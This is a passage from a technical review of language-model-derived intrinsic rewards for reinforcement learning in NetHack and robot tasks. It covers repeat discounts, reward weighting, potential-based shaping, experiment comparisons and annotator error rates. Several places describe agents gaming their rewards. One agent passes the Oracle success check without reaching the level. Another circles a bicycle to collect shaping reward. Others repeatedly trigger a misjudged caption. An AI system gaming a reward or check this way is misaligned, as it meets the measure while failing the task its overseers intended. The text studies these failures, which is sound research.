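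In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the word-similarity baseline, ELLM-BoW, never succeeded without the discount. This is probably because word similarity gives some reward to a great many captions, and the method has no threshold to remove small rewards. Without a discount, an agent can therefore earn more reward from a common, vaguely relevant message than from rare progress.

On its own, the discount is a kind of novelty bonus, since it favours messages that haven't yet appeared in the episode. Klissarov and colleagues tested whether this was enough by giving every message a reward of 1 without using a language model, presumably with the discount still in place. The resulting agent was not competitive with Motif and made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task, so the annotator's judgement is needed as well.

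The discount also reduces the reward for repeated progress as much as for idle repetition. "You descend the stairs." is among Motif's best-rewarded messages, but the fifth descent in an episode gets 1/125 of the reward for the first, even if each one takes the hero to a new level.

Captions that differ only in a number are not discounted as repeats, because each has its own count. The messages that Motif's gold-collecting prompt promoted most include separate ones for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 gold pieces. If each message is worth 1 before the discount, five piles of these sizes give a total reward of 5, whereas five piles of the same size give 1.19. A designer could prevent this by replacing numbers with a placeholder when counting, while keeping the exact caption for the label. Most designers would not want to do the same with monster names, because the classifier's total for the three kills in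 the six-step episode would fall from 2.125 to 1.16, and the agent would have less reason to fight new kinds of monster.

The rule also works only for rewards that are never negative. If the agent lost one point for the first time it kicked the kitten, it would lose only a thousandth of a point for the tenth. Motif and ONI avoid this problem because their labels and cut-offs leave no negative rewards.

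### A reward that shrinks over the whole of training

ONI's counts restart with each episode, so the first newt still earns the full reward after a billion steps. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2025), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, let the reward decline over training instead. Their agent, DLLM, learns a model of its environment and practises on short imagined sequences of events. In Crafter, GPT-4 suggests five goals every ten steps, such as placing a table. An encoder turns the goals and the imagined events into vectors, and the reward at step $t$ is

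$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\alpha\sum_{k} w^k_t\, i_k\,\mathbb{I}[t=t_k].$$

Here $w^k_t$ is the similarity between the event and goal $k$, and $t_k$ is the first step in the sequence where this similarity passes a threshold. The agent therefore gets a reward for each goal at most once per sequence. The scale $\alpha$ is normally 1.

The factor $i_k$ is the goal's current value. It comes from random network distillation, applied to the text of the goal instead of to the screen. The more often a goal has come up in training, the smaller the prediction error and the less the goal is worth. (The printed formula also subtracts a running mean, so a goal more familiar than average would have a negative value.)

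Liu and colleagues removed or changed these parts one at a time and compared Crafter scores, which summarise how often agents unlock the game's 22 achievements. The scores are averages over five runs of a million steps each.

| Version of DLLM | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 26.4 |
| Goal values stay fixed during training | 14.3 |
| A goal can pay repeatedly in one sequence | 17.1 |
| Scale $\alpha$ = 2 | 20.3 |
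| Scale $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 23.9 |

DreamerV3, the agent that DLLM builds on, scored 14.5 without a language model. Fixing the goal values therefore removed the whole benefit of GPT-4's suggestions. Agents with fixed values did slightly better early in training and much worse later, which is consistent with their having kept repeating easy goals.

DLLM reduces a goal's reward according to how often the goal comes up, even if the agent hasn't achieved it. If GPT-4 keeps suggesting a difficult goal, the reward may lose most of its value before the agent can reach the goal, a problem that ONI's count doesn't have. In a NetHack task where the extrinsic reward is still zero after a billion steps, the agent would have nothing to learn from if its intrinsic reward had faded by then.

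### How much weight to give the intrinsic reward

Zheng and colleagues chose these values for $\beta$, the weight on ONI's intrinsic reward:

| ONI variant | $\beta$ on the score task | $\beta$ on the sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Classification | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The effect of these weights depends on the scale of the extrinsic reward, which the system multiplies by 0.1 on the score task and by 10 on the sparse tasks. With $\beta=0.5$ and the repeat discount, a caption labelled helpful can add at most 0.6 to the agent's reward per episode, which equals the reward for 6 points of game score on the score task. With $\beta=0.1$, the maximum equals the reward for 1.2 points.

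Zheng and colleagues found that smaller weights balanced the two rewards better on the score task. The game score already increases with kills, gold and descents, so the agent needs less extra guidance, and a large intrinsic reward can lead it to do things that don't raise the score.

On the sparse tasks, larger weights did better. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why, but a large weight seems at least fairly safe. Reaching the Oracle gives a reward of 50, or 500 after scaling. With $\gamma=0.99$, that 500 is worth 0.5 from 687 steps away, the same as one new helpful message under lookup. An agent that knows the way therefore has more to gain from the Oracle than from any single message once it is within about 690 steps, while the messages guide it when it is further away.

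Until the agent first reaches the Oracle, $\beta$ multiplies every reward it receives, so the weight doesn't change which policy is best, though it can still affect how fast the agent learns. PPO's training objective here also includes a bonus for varied actions, and a very small intrinsic reward may not outweigh it.

The ranking variant was less sensitive to the weight and did only slightly better with larger values on the sparse tasks. It probably needs a smaller $\beta$ because its rewards can be well above 1. In the earlier example with 85% blank screens, if every message scored exactly 0.2, each would earn 2.4 because its score would be 2.4 standard deviations above the running mean. The other two variants would give at most 1.

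Klissarov and colleagues varied the extrinsic weight instead and kept the intrinsic weight at 0.1. On the score task, Motif did best when the extrinsic weight was also about 0.1, the same balance that ONI's lookup and classification variants use. Raising the extrinsic weight lowered the agents' game scores until they were no better than those of agents without an intrinsic reward.

The results for $\alpha$ in DLLM also show that the weight can be too large or too small. Liu and colleagues call the outcome with $\alpha=2$ catastrophic, which seems too strong, since the agent scored 20.3 and DreamerV3 alone scored 14.5. But their explanation that a large weight makes the agent pursue intrinsic rewards at the expense of the game's own rewards is plausible.

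A designer can reduce the weight during training instead of keeping it fixed. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm called PIES that does this, so that by the end of training the additional reward no longer affects which policy is best. The designer can also give the additional reward a form that can't change the best policy at any weight.

### Potential-based shaping

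Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified such a form. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it is. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an additional reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over $T$ steps, the potential that the agent gains at one step cancels against the potential it gives up at the next, and only the two ends remain:

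$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

In a task that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy remains the best. This holds even if the potential is completely wrong or is multiplied by a weight.

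The same cancellation prevents the agent from earning reward by going in circles. Suppose an open door has a potential of 1 and a closed one 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, opening the door earns 0.99. Closing it at the next step gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the agent gains nothing overall. With a plain bonus of 1 for every opening, it could earn reward forever by opening and closing the door. Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of reward shaping to additional rewards that don't have this form. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper describe one in which an agent rode a simulated bicycle in circles to collect its shaping reward.

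They also prove that the form is necessary, in the sense that any other additional reward could make a worse policy look best in some environment. Another form may still work if the designer knows more about the environment, but ONI's and Motif's rewards have no general guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in tasks that end, the potential of every final state must also be zero, because no later step can cancel a nonzero potential. Otherwise, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on where and when the episode stopped.

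In NetHack, this would mean that an agent loses all the reward it has gained when it dies. Suppose the agent starts in front of a closed door with a potential of 0, opens it (potential 1), enters a treasure room (2) and dies (0). Its rewards are 0.99, 0.98 and −2. After discounting, they add up to $0.99+0.97-1.96=0$, the same as if it had died in front of the door.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) objects to this consequence. If the only extrinsic reward is for reaching a goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. The paper therefore gives up the zero final potential, and the guarantee with it, to speed up learning more. Shaping with a zero final potential can still help early in training, because the agent receives the 0.99 for the door at once and loses it only later, which makes good actions easier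 to recognise. It does not raise the return of episodes that narrowly miss the goal.

An annotator's scores could serve as a potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to help build the potential, and keeps improving the potential while the agent trains. The paper cites a 2012 result that the best policy stays the same even when the potential changes during training. In principle, then, an ONI reward model could supply the potential while it keeps learning. It is less clear how much such changes disturb the agent's learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner unresolved.

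Rewards that depend on an episode's history, such as those with a repeat discount, can't be derived from a potential over single states. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theory to potentials over arbitrary variables and converts any intrinsic reward into this form. The simplest way to do this is to give the rewards as usual and subtract them all at the end of the episode, each scaled up to offset discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 given 500 steps before the end requires a final penalty of about 152, and one given 1,000 steps before requires about 23,000. Penalties of this size would probably make PPO unstable in a game as long as NetHack.

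### Paying for changes in score

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used differences between scores for another purpose. A language model compared two consecutive states and answered whether the move from the first to the second was good. A Bradley–Terry model turned these preferences into a score $\sigma(s)$ for each state. The agent's main reward was then the score-difference reward

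$$r(s_t)=\sigma(s_t)-\sigma(s_{t-1}).$$

Lin and colleagues call the score a potential, but unlike Ng and colleagues, they don't multiply the new score by a discount factor, and they replace the task's own reward with the difference in scores instead of adding the two. Ng and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't apply. It wouldn't help here anyway, because a potential-based reward on its own gives every policy the same return in an endless task.

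Without the discount factor, policies do differ. Let $S=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma(s_t)$ be the return if the agent receives the scores themselves. In an endless task, the return from the differences is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big[\sigma(s_t)-\sigma(s_{t-1})\big]
= S-\big[\sigma(s_0)+\gamma S\big]
=(1-\gamma)\,S-\sigma(s_0).$$

The starting score is the same for every policy, and $1-\gamma$ is a positive constant, so the policy that maximises one return also maximises the other. If a wrong score makes the wrong policy best when the reward is the score itself, that policy is also best when the reward is the score difference. The two rewards differ in how easily the agent learns from them and in what happens when episodes end.

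Rewarding changes in score makes learning easier in one respect, because the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry score cancels out and the reward needs no normalisation to set its zero point.

For an episode that ends after $T$ steps, the return is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma(s_t)+\gamma^{T-1}\sigma(s_T)-\sigma(s_0).$$

This is the same return as if the agent had stayed in its final state forever. Designers usually want this in a task with a goal. Suppose the goal scores 2.0 and the square next to it 1.9. An agent that receives the scores directly can wait on that square and earn 1.9 at every step, for a return of 190 with $\gamma=0.99$, whereas entering the goal earns 2.0 once. With score differences, waiting earns 0 and entering the goal earns 0.1.

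The same property would be less desirable in NetHack, because a hero who dies just after reaching a high-scoring state keeps the gain unless the final screen gets a low score. NetHack captions also suit this reward poorly because they mostly describe events, not lasting conditions. The table applies the reward to the ranking scores of the six-step episode, assuming that the screen before step 1 was blank.

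| Step | Caption | Score | Score-difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You kill the newt!" | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | "You kill the jackal!" | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | "That door is closed." | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| 4 | "You kill the newt!" | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | "You find a hidden passage." | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | (blank) | −0.9 | −2.7 |

When the reward is the change in score, the agent gets almost nothing for the jackal because it comes straight after a newt. The blank screen at the end cancels all the earlier reward, so the rewards add up to zero before discounting. Score differences make more sense for a quantity that persists, such as the dungeon level or the distance to a goal.

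### How score differences performed

Lin and colleagues tested their reward in six environments of this kind. Three were grids with zero, one and two locked doors on the way to a goal. The other three were simulated robot tasks: balancing a pole, reaching for a target and hopping forward. They compared using score differences as the reward with using the scores themselves, normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

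In the grids, they could check the rankings against the correct ones. The table shows the share of 1,000 pairs that each language model ranked correctly, then the share that the score model trained on its rankings ranked correctly.

| Environment | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 69% / 77% | 76% / 89% | 93% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| One lock | 54% / 55% | 65% / 74% | 89% / 97% | 98% / 98% |
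| Two locks | 58% / 66% | 60% / 66% | 90% / 96% | 99% / 99% |

These language models are now old, and current ones would probably do better on such simple grids, but comparing the two figures in each cell is still useful. The score model was never less accurate than the rankings it learned from, and often clearly better, because errors about one pair partly cancel against correct answers about similar pairs.

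With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, agents trained on score differences learned fastest in the grids and reached the highest returns. With rankings from the two weaker models, no method worked in the grids with locks. On the robot tasks, score differences mostly matched or slightly beat rewarding the score directly, but rewarding the score directly did better in some cases with the weaker models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt for the hopping robot task, in which they asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. The weaker models then encouraged the robot to move ever faster, when it only had to keep moving forward.

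They also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at each step, trying several sizes of penalty in the grid with one lock. Agents trained on score differences learned with nearly all of them, but many of the penalties prevented learning when the score itself was the reward. The example of the square next to the goal suggests why. When the score is the reward, waiting there is worthwhile unless the penalty exceeds 1.9, but it is never worthwhile with score differences. The scores came from correct rankings, so this test isolates the form of the reward from the annotator's errors, though there were only three runs per setting.

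### Inconsistent answers and repeated queries

Lin and colleagues' main argument for score differences is that they shrink the reward when the annotator's answers are inconsistent. They present each pair to the language model several times and train the score model on all the answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that rank state $a$ above state $b$. The loss for the pair is the same cross-entropy as in Motif, with $p$ as the target. Lin and colleagues prove that inconsistent answers pull the two scores together. If the answers split evenly, the target is ½, as after an abstention in Motif, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(a)=\sigma(b)$. Moving between the two states then earns a reward of zero.

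For other splits, the best-fitting score gap is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If nine out of ten answers are for $a$, the gap is 2.2, and if six out of ten are, it is 0.4. The reward therefore shrinks as the answers become less consistent.

Using the score directly as the reward doesn't have this property. If the annotator's answers are inconsistent throughout a region, all states there get about the same score, which could be 1.5. The agent would then receive a reward of 1.5 at every step it spent there.

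The proof treats each pair separately, so it ignores how other pairs affect the scores. Suppose the annotator is undecided between $a$ and $b$ but consistently prefers $a$ to a third state $c$, and $c$ to $b$. The other two pairs then push the scores of $a$ and $b$ apart. In a trained network, pairs with similar states can have the same effect. Lin and colleagues' maps of the scores are reassuring, because when the rankings were inconsistent in only one part of the two-lock grid, the scores elsewhere still rose gradually along the correct path.

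One experiment tested how many queries are enough by adding random errors to correct rankings for the two-lock grid. When 60% of the answers were correct, agents trained on one answer per pair had a return of about zero, while agents trained on ten answers per pair came close to the best possible return.

The binomial distribution makes this less surprising. If each of ten independent answers is correct with probability 0.6, the majority is right for 63% of pairs and wrong for 17%, and 20% are ties. Ties contribute no reward signal, and wrong majorities are usually narrow, so they create small gaps. The score model then smooths out some of the remaining errors. However, this approach needs ten times as many answers per pair, and using the extra answers on new pairs might have helped just as much.

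Multiple answers also helped with a real annotator. When Mixtral gave five answers per pair instead of one, agents trained on score differences learned faster and achieved higher returns in all four environments tested. The gain was largest in the grid with one lock.

But the near-perfect result with ten answers depends on the errors being random. Suppose a language model always approves of steps towards the goal, even when the agent first has to go back for a key. It then gives the same wrong answer all ten times, so $p$ is 1 and the score model learns a large gap in the wrong direction. At a low temperature, such as the 0.1 that ONI uses, consistent answers aren't even a good sign of confidence, because the language model tends to repeat its most likely answer.

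Lin and colleagues' method also requires drawing consecutive states from the environment before training, which is easy in a small simulator. ONI could draw them from the agent's own experience, but most consecutive NetHack screens are blank, so most comparisons would be between two identical captions.

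## How the methods compare in experiments

ONI's lookup, classification and ranking variants use the same system and annotator, so their results are easier to compare than those of methods built by different teams. Zheng and colleagues tested all three against Motif, ELLM-BoW (a word-similarity baseline), and agents trained only on extrinsic reward.

### Four NetHack tasks

In the Score task, the extrinsic reward is the in-game score, which rises often. The other three tasks reward the agent only for finding the Oracle, a character who lives between dungeon levels 5 and 9, or for reaching the staircase on the third or fourth level. Each method had five runs of 2 billion steps, each with a different random seed. Zheng and colleagues left out novelty bonuses such as RND because these hadn't helped on the same tasks in Motif's experiments.

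The results appear as learning curves, without a table of final values. The scales of the plots give a rough idea of how well the best agents did.

| Task | Highest mark on the plot's scale | Extrinsic reward alone | ONI's classifier and Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2,000 points | reasonably good | about equal |
| Oracle | 40% success | no success | Motif better |
| Level 3 staircase | 80% success | no success | about equal |
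| Level 4 staircase | 80% success | no success | about equal |

Lookup often came close to the classifier, which had a small advantage on every task. Ranking did not perform significantly better than classification. ELLM-BoW matched the others or came close.

The draw between the classifier and Motif counts in ONI's favour, because Motif also had its recordings of score-trained agents.

Motif's lead on the Oracle task is hard to interpret. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that Motif's agent passed the game's success check without going down to the Oracle's level. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can exploit this task, but don't report how often each method's agents did so. A method could therefore have a higher success rate because its agents used the exploit more often, not because they played better.

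The result for ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, since five runs can't reveal a moderate difference. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of

$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points},$$

and only a gap of about 15 points would count as significant at the usual 5% level. Ranking could raise the success rate from 40% to 50% and the experiment would probably miss it.

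One of the other plots may show such an advantage. When Zheng and colleagues varied the annotator's hardware, the scale for Oracle success went up to 30% for lookup, 40% for classification and 60% for ranking. The scales also have to fit the shaded error bands, so the higher limit for ranking may only mean that its runs varied more.

The ranking variant also differs from the other two in its inputs, prompt, number of annotations and reward weight, so the experiment shows which complete method worked, but not whether labels or preferences are the better basis for a reward.

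### Training on the intrinsic reward alone

Zheng and colleagues trained agents without the game's extrinsic reward, so the agents couldn't use it to make up for a poor intrinsic reward. They measured each agent's experience level, dungeon level, gold and "scout" (the number of different locations it explored). All three ONI variants made progress on every measure, and the classifier beat Motif on three of the four.

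This is a good result for a reward built entirely from the agent's own experience. Motif again used recordings of agents trained on the game score, so strictly speaking it doesn't belong in a test without extrinsic reward. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why the classifier did better. It may be because ONI's annotator labels messages from the current agent, while Motif's reward model learned from other agents' games.

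The kills, gold and descents requested in the prompt also count directly towards three of the measures. Exploration is the only measure not in the prompt, but an agent has to explore to find stairs and gold.

Progress was modest in absolute terms. The game has more than 50 dungeon levels, but the scale for dungeon level ends at 3. The highest mark for experience level is 4.

### Keeping one label in a hundred

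Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded labels before they reached the lookup table, keeping 10% in one version and 1% in another. Lookup and classification differed most clearly on the Oracle task with 1% of the labels, where performance collapsed with lookup but not with the classifier.

The full condition in this test had roughly 200,000 to 300,000 annotations, so keeping 1% left only 2,000 to 3,000. The vertical axis for average return goes up to 20. Finding the Oracle gives a reward of 50, so an average return of 20 means success in 40% of episodes, which agrees with the main experiment.

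Lookup suffers when the table is incomplete because the agent gets no reward for messages missing from it. Suppose an agent meets 40 different helpful messages in an episode, each worth a total reward of about 1 after the repeat discount. A complete table would give 40 per episode. If each message has a 10% chance of being in the table, the expected total is 4, and with a 1% chance it is 0.4. In the 1% case, many agents would get no intrinsic reward in a whole episode, and PPO would learn much as it does without intrinsic rewards.

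If the newt's label were lost, lookup would give a reward of 0 at every step of the six-step episode. A classifier that still had labels for a goblin and a rat could reward both newts and the jackal.

The classifier's result is more impressive because it may never have trained continuously. Continuous training requires 25,000 labels, and if ONI counts only the labels it keeps, the 1% condition never reached that number. The classifier would then have learned only from the few updates after each new batch of labels. Those updates were apparently enough for it to recognise the messages that matter on the way to the Oracle. This result also fits the earlier finding that doubling the number of annotations didn't help. For the classifier on this task, a few thousand labels seem to work as well as several hundred thousand.

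The size of lookup's disadvantage depends on whether the agent can send a caption to the annotator again after its label is discarded, which Zheng and colleagues don't describe. The agent may resend the caption the next time it appears, because it is still missing from the table. Common captions would then get many chances to enter the table, and lookup would mainly lose the rewards for rarer ones. If each caption had only one chance, lookup could permanently lose the reward for something as common as killing a newt.

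In either case, the test measures the effect of missing labels. Discarding labels at random does not change the share of wrong ones among the rest, and no ONI experiment deliberately corrupts labels. A classifier that performs well with 99% fewer labels might still perform badly if 20% of its labels were wrong.

### How far the early game explains the results

The repetitive messages of the early game probably helped lookup and may also have hidden an advantage of ranking. Zheng and colleagues expect ranking to be more useful where agents see more kinds of events, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

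ELLM-BoW's success supports the view that these tasks are easy. If summed word vectors identify useful messages well enough, an annotator's finer distinctions can't add much. Tasks on which most sensible rewards work reveal little about which way of making rewards is better.

A more demanding test of lookup could randomly rephrase the game's messages, so that fewer captions match exactly, and otherwise leave the game unchanged. Ranking would be harder to test, because the agents would have to get far enough to reach events worth much more than a few coins, such as finding an artifact.

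Longer runs might also change the order of the methods. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained NetHack agents for 40 billion steps, 20 times as many as ONI's 2 billion. Their method learned more slowly than the others at first and overtook them only after about 5 billion steps. It is quite different from ONI's, but the result shows that a ranking after 2 billion steps may not hold in longer runs.

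Matthews and colleagues also criticise the game score as a measure of progress, as several earlier papers have done. An agent can keep raising its score by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. They therefore train on the scout measure. Each level's finite map limits how much an agent can gain there, so it has to go deeper to keep increasing the measure. ONI's results on the staircase tasks and the scout measure are probably better evidence of progress than its game scores.

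### Preferences, scores, code and similarity

The strongest evidence for preferences comes from another comparison. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, trained agents without any reward from the environment, using four kinds of reward derived from language models:

- a score from 0 to 5 for each observation
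- a Bradley–Terry model fitted to preferences, as in Motif
- a reward function that the language model writes as code
- the similarity between an observation's vector and a goal's vector.

The tests covered NetHack, the word game Wordle, web tasks such as ticking checkboxes, and three tasks with a simulated robot arm. In the robot tasks, the annotator judged camera images instead of text. Each result was an average over ten runs.

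Preferences were the only method that produced useful rewards in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell much further behind in NetHack. Similarity did worst overall. Code depended heavily on extra information. When GPT-4o wrote a reward for the robot from camera images, the success rate was 0% without an expert demonstration and 79% with one.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives a reason to expect this advantage. A language model's direct output may reliably detect success, but it is often not nuanced enough to show how good a state is relative to all the alternatives. Comparing two states makes those alternatives explicit.

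The NetHack result differs from ONI's, where labels did about as well as preferences, but ONI's labelling task is easier. Its annotator chooses between two options and sees four worked examples, while the scoring prompt offers six options, from 0 to 5, and no examples. To give consistent scores, the annotator must apply the same standard in thousands of separate calls. ONI's classifier can also smooth out some inconsistencies by learning from similar captions. Klissarov and colleagues tested neither lookup nor a thresholded classifier, so their result is evidence against raw scores but doesn't settle the choice between labels and preferences.

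Klissarov and colleagues also tried discouraging repetition in NetHack without Motif's repeat discount. They showed the annotator two sequences of observations and changed the prompt so that it would disfavour repetitive ones. Agents did about as well as with the discount, but only when the reward depended on recent history and the annotator judged new experience during training. With preferences collected in advance, performance collapsed. They think this happened because the agent's policy changes so often.

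This independently supports judging observations during training, as ONI does, though the evidence comes from a reward without a repeat discount. With the discount, Motif works well using preferences collected in advance.

Preferences still depend on the annotator model's training. When a robot had to sweep an object into a hole, an agent trained with rewards from an unmodified image model succeeded only 15% of the time. Training the image model further on about 100 captioned images improved the agent's results considerably. With this extra training for the robot tasks, preference-based rewards matched human-designed rewards across the four settings, with average scores of 89.9 and 86.3 respectively.

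### Choosing between two failures

A preference is useful only if the annotator can tell which option is better, which is hard early in training, when the agent does almost everything badly. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem query ambiguity. In the paper's example, a robot arm is supposed to press a button. It veers upwards in one attempt and drifts back and to the left in the other. Neither attempt gets close, and neither is obviously better.

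GPT-4o-mini chose between pairs of short movement sequences written out as coordinates. On the button task, its preferences matched those implied by the task's true reward for only 58.2% of pairs, when guessing would give about 50%. The agent's performance stayed poor throughout training.

Tu and colleagues raised agreement to 64.8% by presenting each pair twice, in both orders, and discarding it if the answers conflicted. The agent still didn't learn the task. They then had the language model invent a better movement sequence to compare with a real one. The invented sequence didn't have to be physically possible, because only the reward model learned from it. Agreement rose to 72.3%, partly because the agent improved and produced attempts that were easier to tell apart.

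With both changes, agents did about as well as those trained on preferences from the true reward, and sometimes better, though they learned more slowly on some of the robot tasks. The table gives results for four of the eight tasks, all from runs with invented sequences.

| Task | Agreement without the order check | Agreement with it | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 63.1% | 72.3% | 36.7% |
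| Open door | 60.1% | 65.2% | 37.9% |
| Unlock door | 66.3% | 71.7% | 34.1% |
| Pull handle | 61.1% | 67.7% | 37.4% |

The order check can't detect an error that the annotator makes in both orders. On the button task, 63.3% of pairs passed the check. If the agreement figure covers only these pairs, 27.7% of them had the wrong preference, so the annotator gave the same wrong answer twice for about 18% of all pairs. Some of these may not be real errors, because the true reward always ranks one attempt above the other, even when the two are nearly identical.

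Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the conflicting pairs with a target of ½, the value that Motif and ONI use for abstentions, but discarding the pairs worked better. Keeping them meant that more than a third of the data pulled scores together, which may have flattened the reward before the model had learned anything useful. Motif's abstentions are probably more reliable, since its annotator explicitly answers "neither" instead of contradicting itself. But ONI's ranking variant also compares examples of early, clumsy play with each other, so discarding some of its abstentions would be worth testing.

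Labels avoid this problem because an annotator can label both failed attempts unhelpful. However, the agent then can't learn which attempt came closer to succeeding, as it could from a correct preference. A larger annotator can make preferences more reliable. On a drawer-opening task, GPT-4o's preferences agreed with the true reward more often than GPT-4o-mini's, and it rated more pairs as equal, but it cost about 20 times as much per token.

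### Later systems

More recent work has extended Motif's approach to new settings, with mixed results. *SENSEI* (2025) builds its reward from a vision-language model's judgements of which of two images is more interesting. Like Motif, it starts from recordings made in advance. Its agent also learns a model of the environment, seeks out interesting states, and then explores from there towards outcomes it can't yet predict. In both test environments, it collected more task reward during exploration than Plan2Explore, an established method that doesn't use such judgements. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ratings instead of preferences.

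*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes a case where Motif failed completely. Its annotator, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared episodes without knowing the agent's task and wrongly assumed that the goal was to go somewhere. The reward model then predicted 50.2% of held-out preferences correctly, no better than chance. This result shows that Motif's success with a minimal prompt in NetHack depends on good play being obvious in that game. It is only weak evidence against ranking models in general, since labels given without a goal would probably be no better.

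Two recent NetHack systems share an author with ONI but rely mainly on hand-written rewards. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) spend 30 billion steps training several policies at once, each with its own reward, and a controller that switches between them. They report that the method also works with automatically generated rewards. In Matthews and colleagues' version, the controller weights five rewards, for example for exploring, eating or finding better armour, and changes the weights during the game. Results improved as they added more rewards.

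A controller of this kind could adjust the weight $\beta$ on an annotator's reward too, which a designer would otherwise fix in advance. It could also choose between rewards from labels and rewards from preferences during the game. Nobody seems to have tried either idea with ONI's rewards, or to have independently repeated ONI's comparison of lookup, classification and ranking.

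## What wrong judgements do to learning

ONI's experiments tested missing labels, but an annotator also makes mistakes. The damage to learning depends partly on how many it makes, but more on whether the agent can find the situations the annotator misjudges and return to them.

### True and false positive rates

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of helpful observations that earn a reward, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unhelpful observations that earn one. A NetHack player would call four steps of the six-step episode helpful: the two newts, the jackal and the passage. Lookup rewards two of these (a TPR of 50%), and the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 rewards three (75%). Neither rewards the closed door or the blank screen, so both have an FPR of zero.

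Suppose that errors strike all observations alike. Every helpful observation then has the same chance of a reward, every unhelpful one has the same chance, and the annotator decides afresh each time. If $y^*$ is the correct verdict, 1 or 0, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y^*]=\text{TPR}\cdot y^*+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-y^*)=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,y^*.$$

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for language models that learn from an automatic checker. With a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, a helpful observation earns an average reward of 0.95 and an unhelpful one 0.05. Helpful observations earn more on average whenever TPR exceeds FPR. If the two rates are equal, the reward contains no information, and if FPR is higher, the agent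 learns to avoid helpful observations.

Before any repeat discount, the return over an episode is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t y^*_t\Big]+\text{FPR}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big].$$

The first term is the correct objective, scaled down. The second adds a constant to every step, which favours long episodes, as the arbitrary constant in a ranking model's scores can. Even purely random errors therefore give the agent some reason to avoid risks. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an FPR of 5%, surviving for 1,000 steps instead of 100 adds 1.8 to the return, about as much as two helpful events at the start of the episode.

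### Errors the agent can return to

ONI's annotator doesn't decide afresh each time. Lookup stores its first answer, so even a random slip becomes a fixed property of the caption. The false positive rate then depends on what the agent does:

$$\text{FPR}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{c\in U}p_\pi(c)\,e(c)}{\sum_{c\in U}p_\pi(c)},$$

where $U$ is the set of unhelpful captions, $p_\pi(c)$ the share of steps at which caption $c$ appears under policy $\pi$, and $e(c)$ the chance that it earns a reward.

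With 20 equally common unhelpful captions, an annotator that errs at random on 5% of the occurrences of each gives every caption an average reward of 0.05, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. An annotator that always gets the same caption wrong gives that caption a reward of 1 and the other 19 a reward of 0. Both annotators start with an FPR of 5%, but the second one's can rise as the agent learns. If the misjudged caption is "That door is closed.", the agent can walk into the door at every step. Without a repeat discount, it would receive 1 per step, probably more than from any useful play, and the FPR would rise to 100% although the annotator hadn't changed.

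An error rate measured on one set of observations is therefore a poor predictor of the rate after training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when errors depend on content, their formula describes only an average and leaves a bias.

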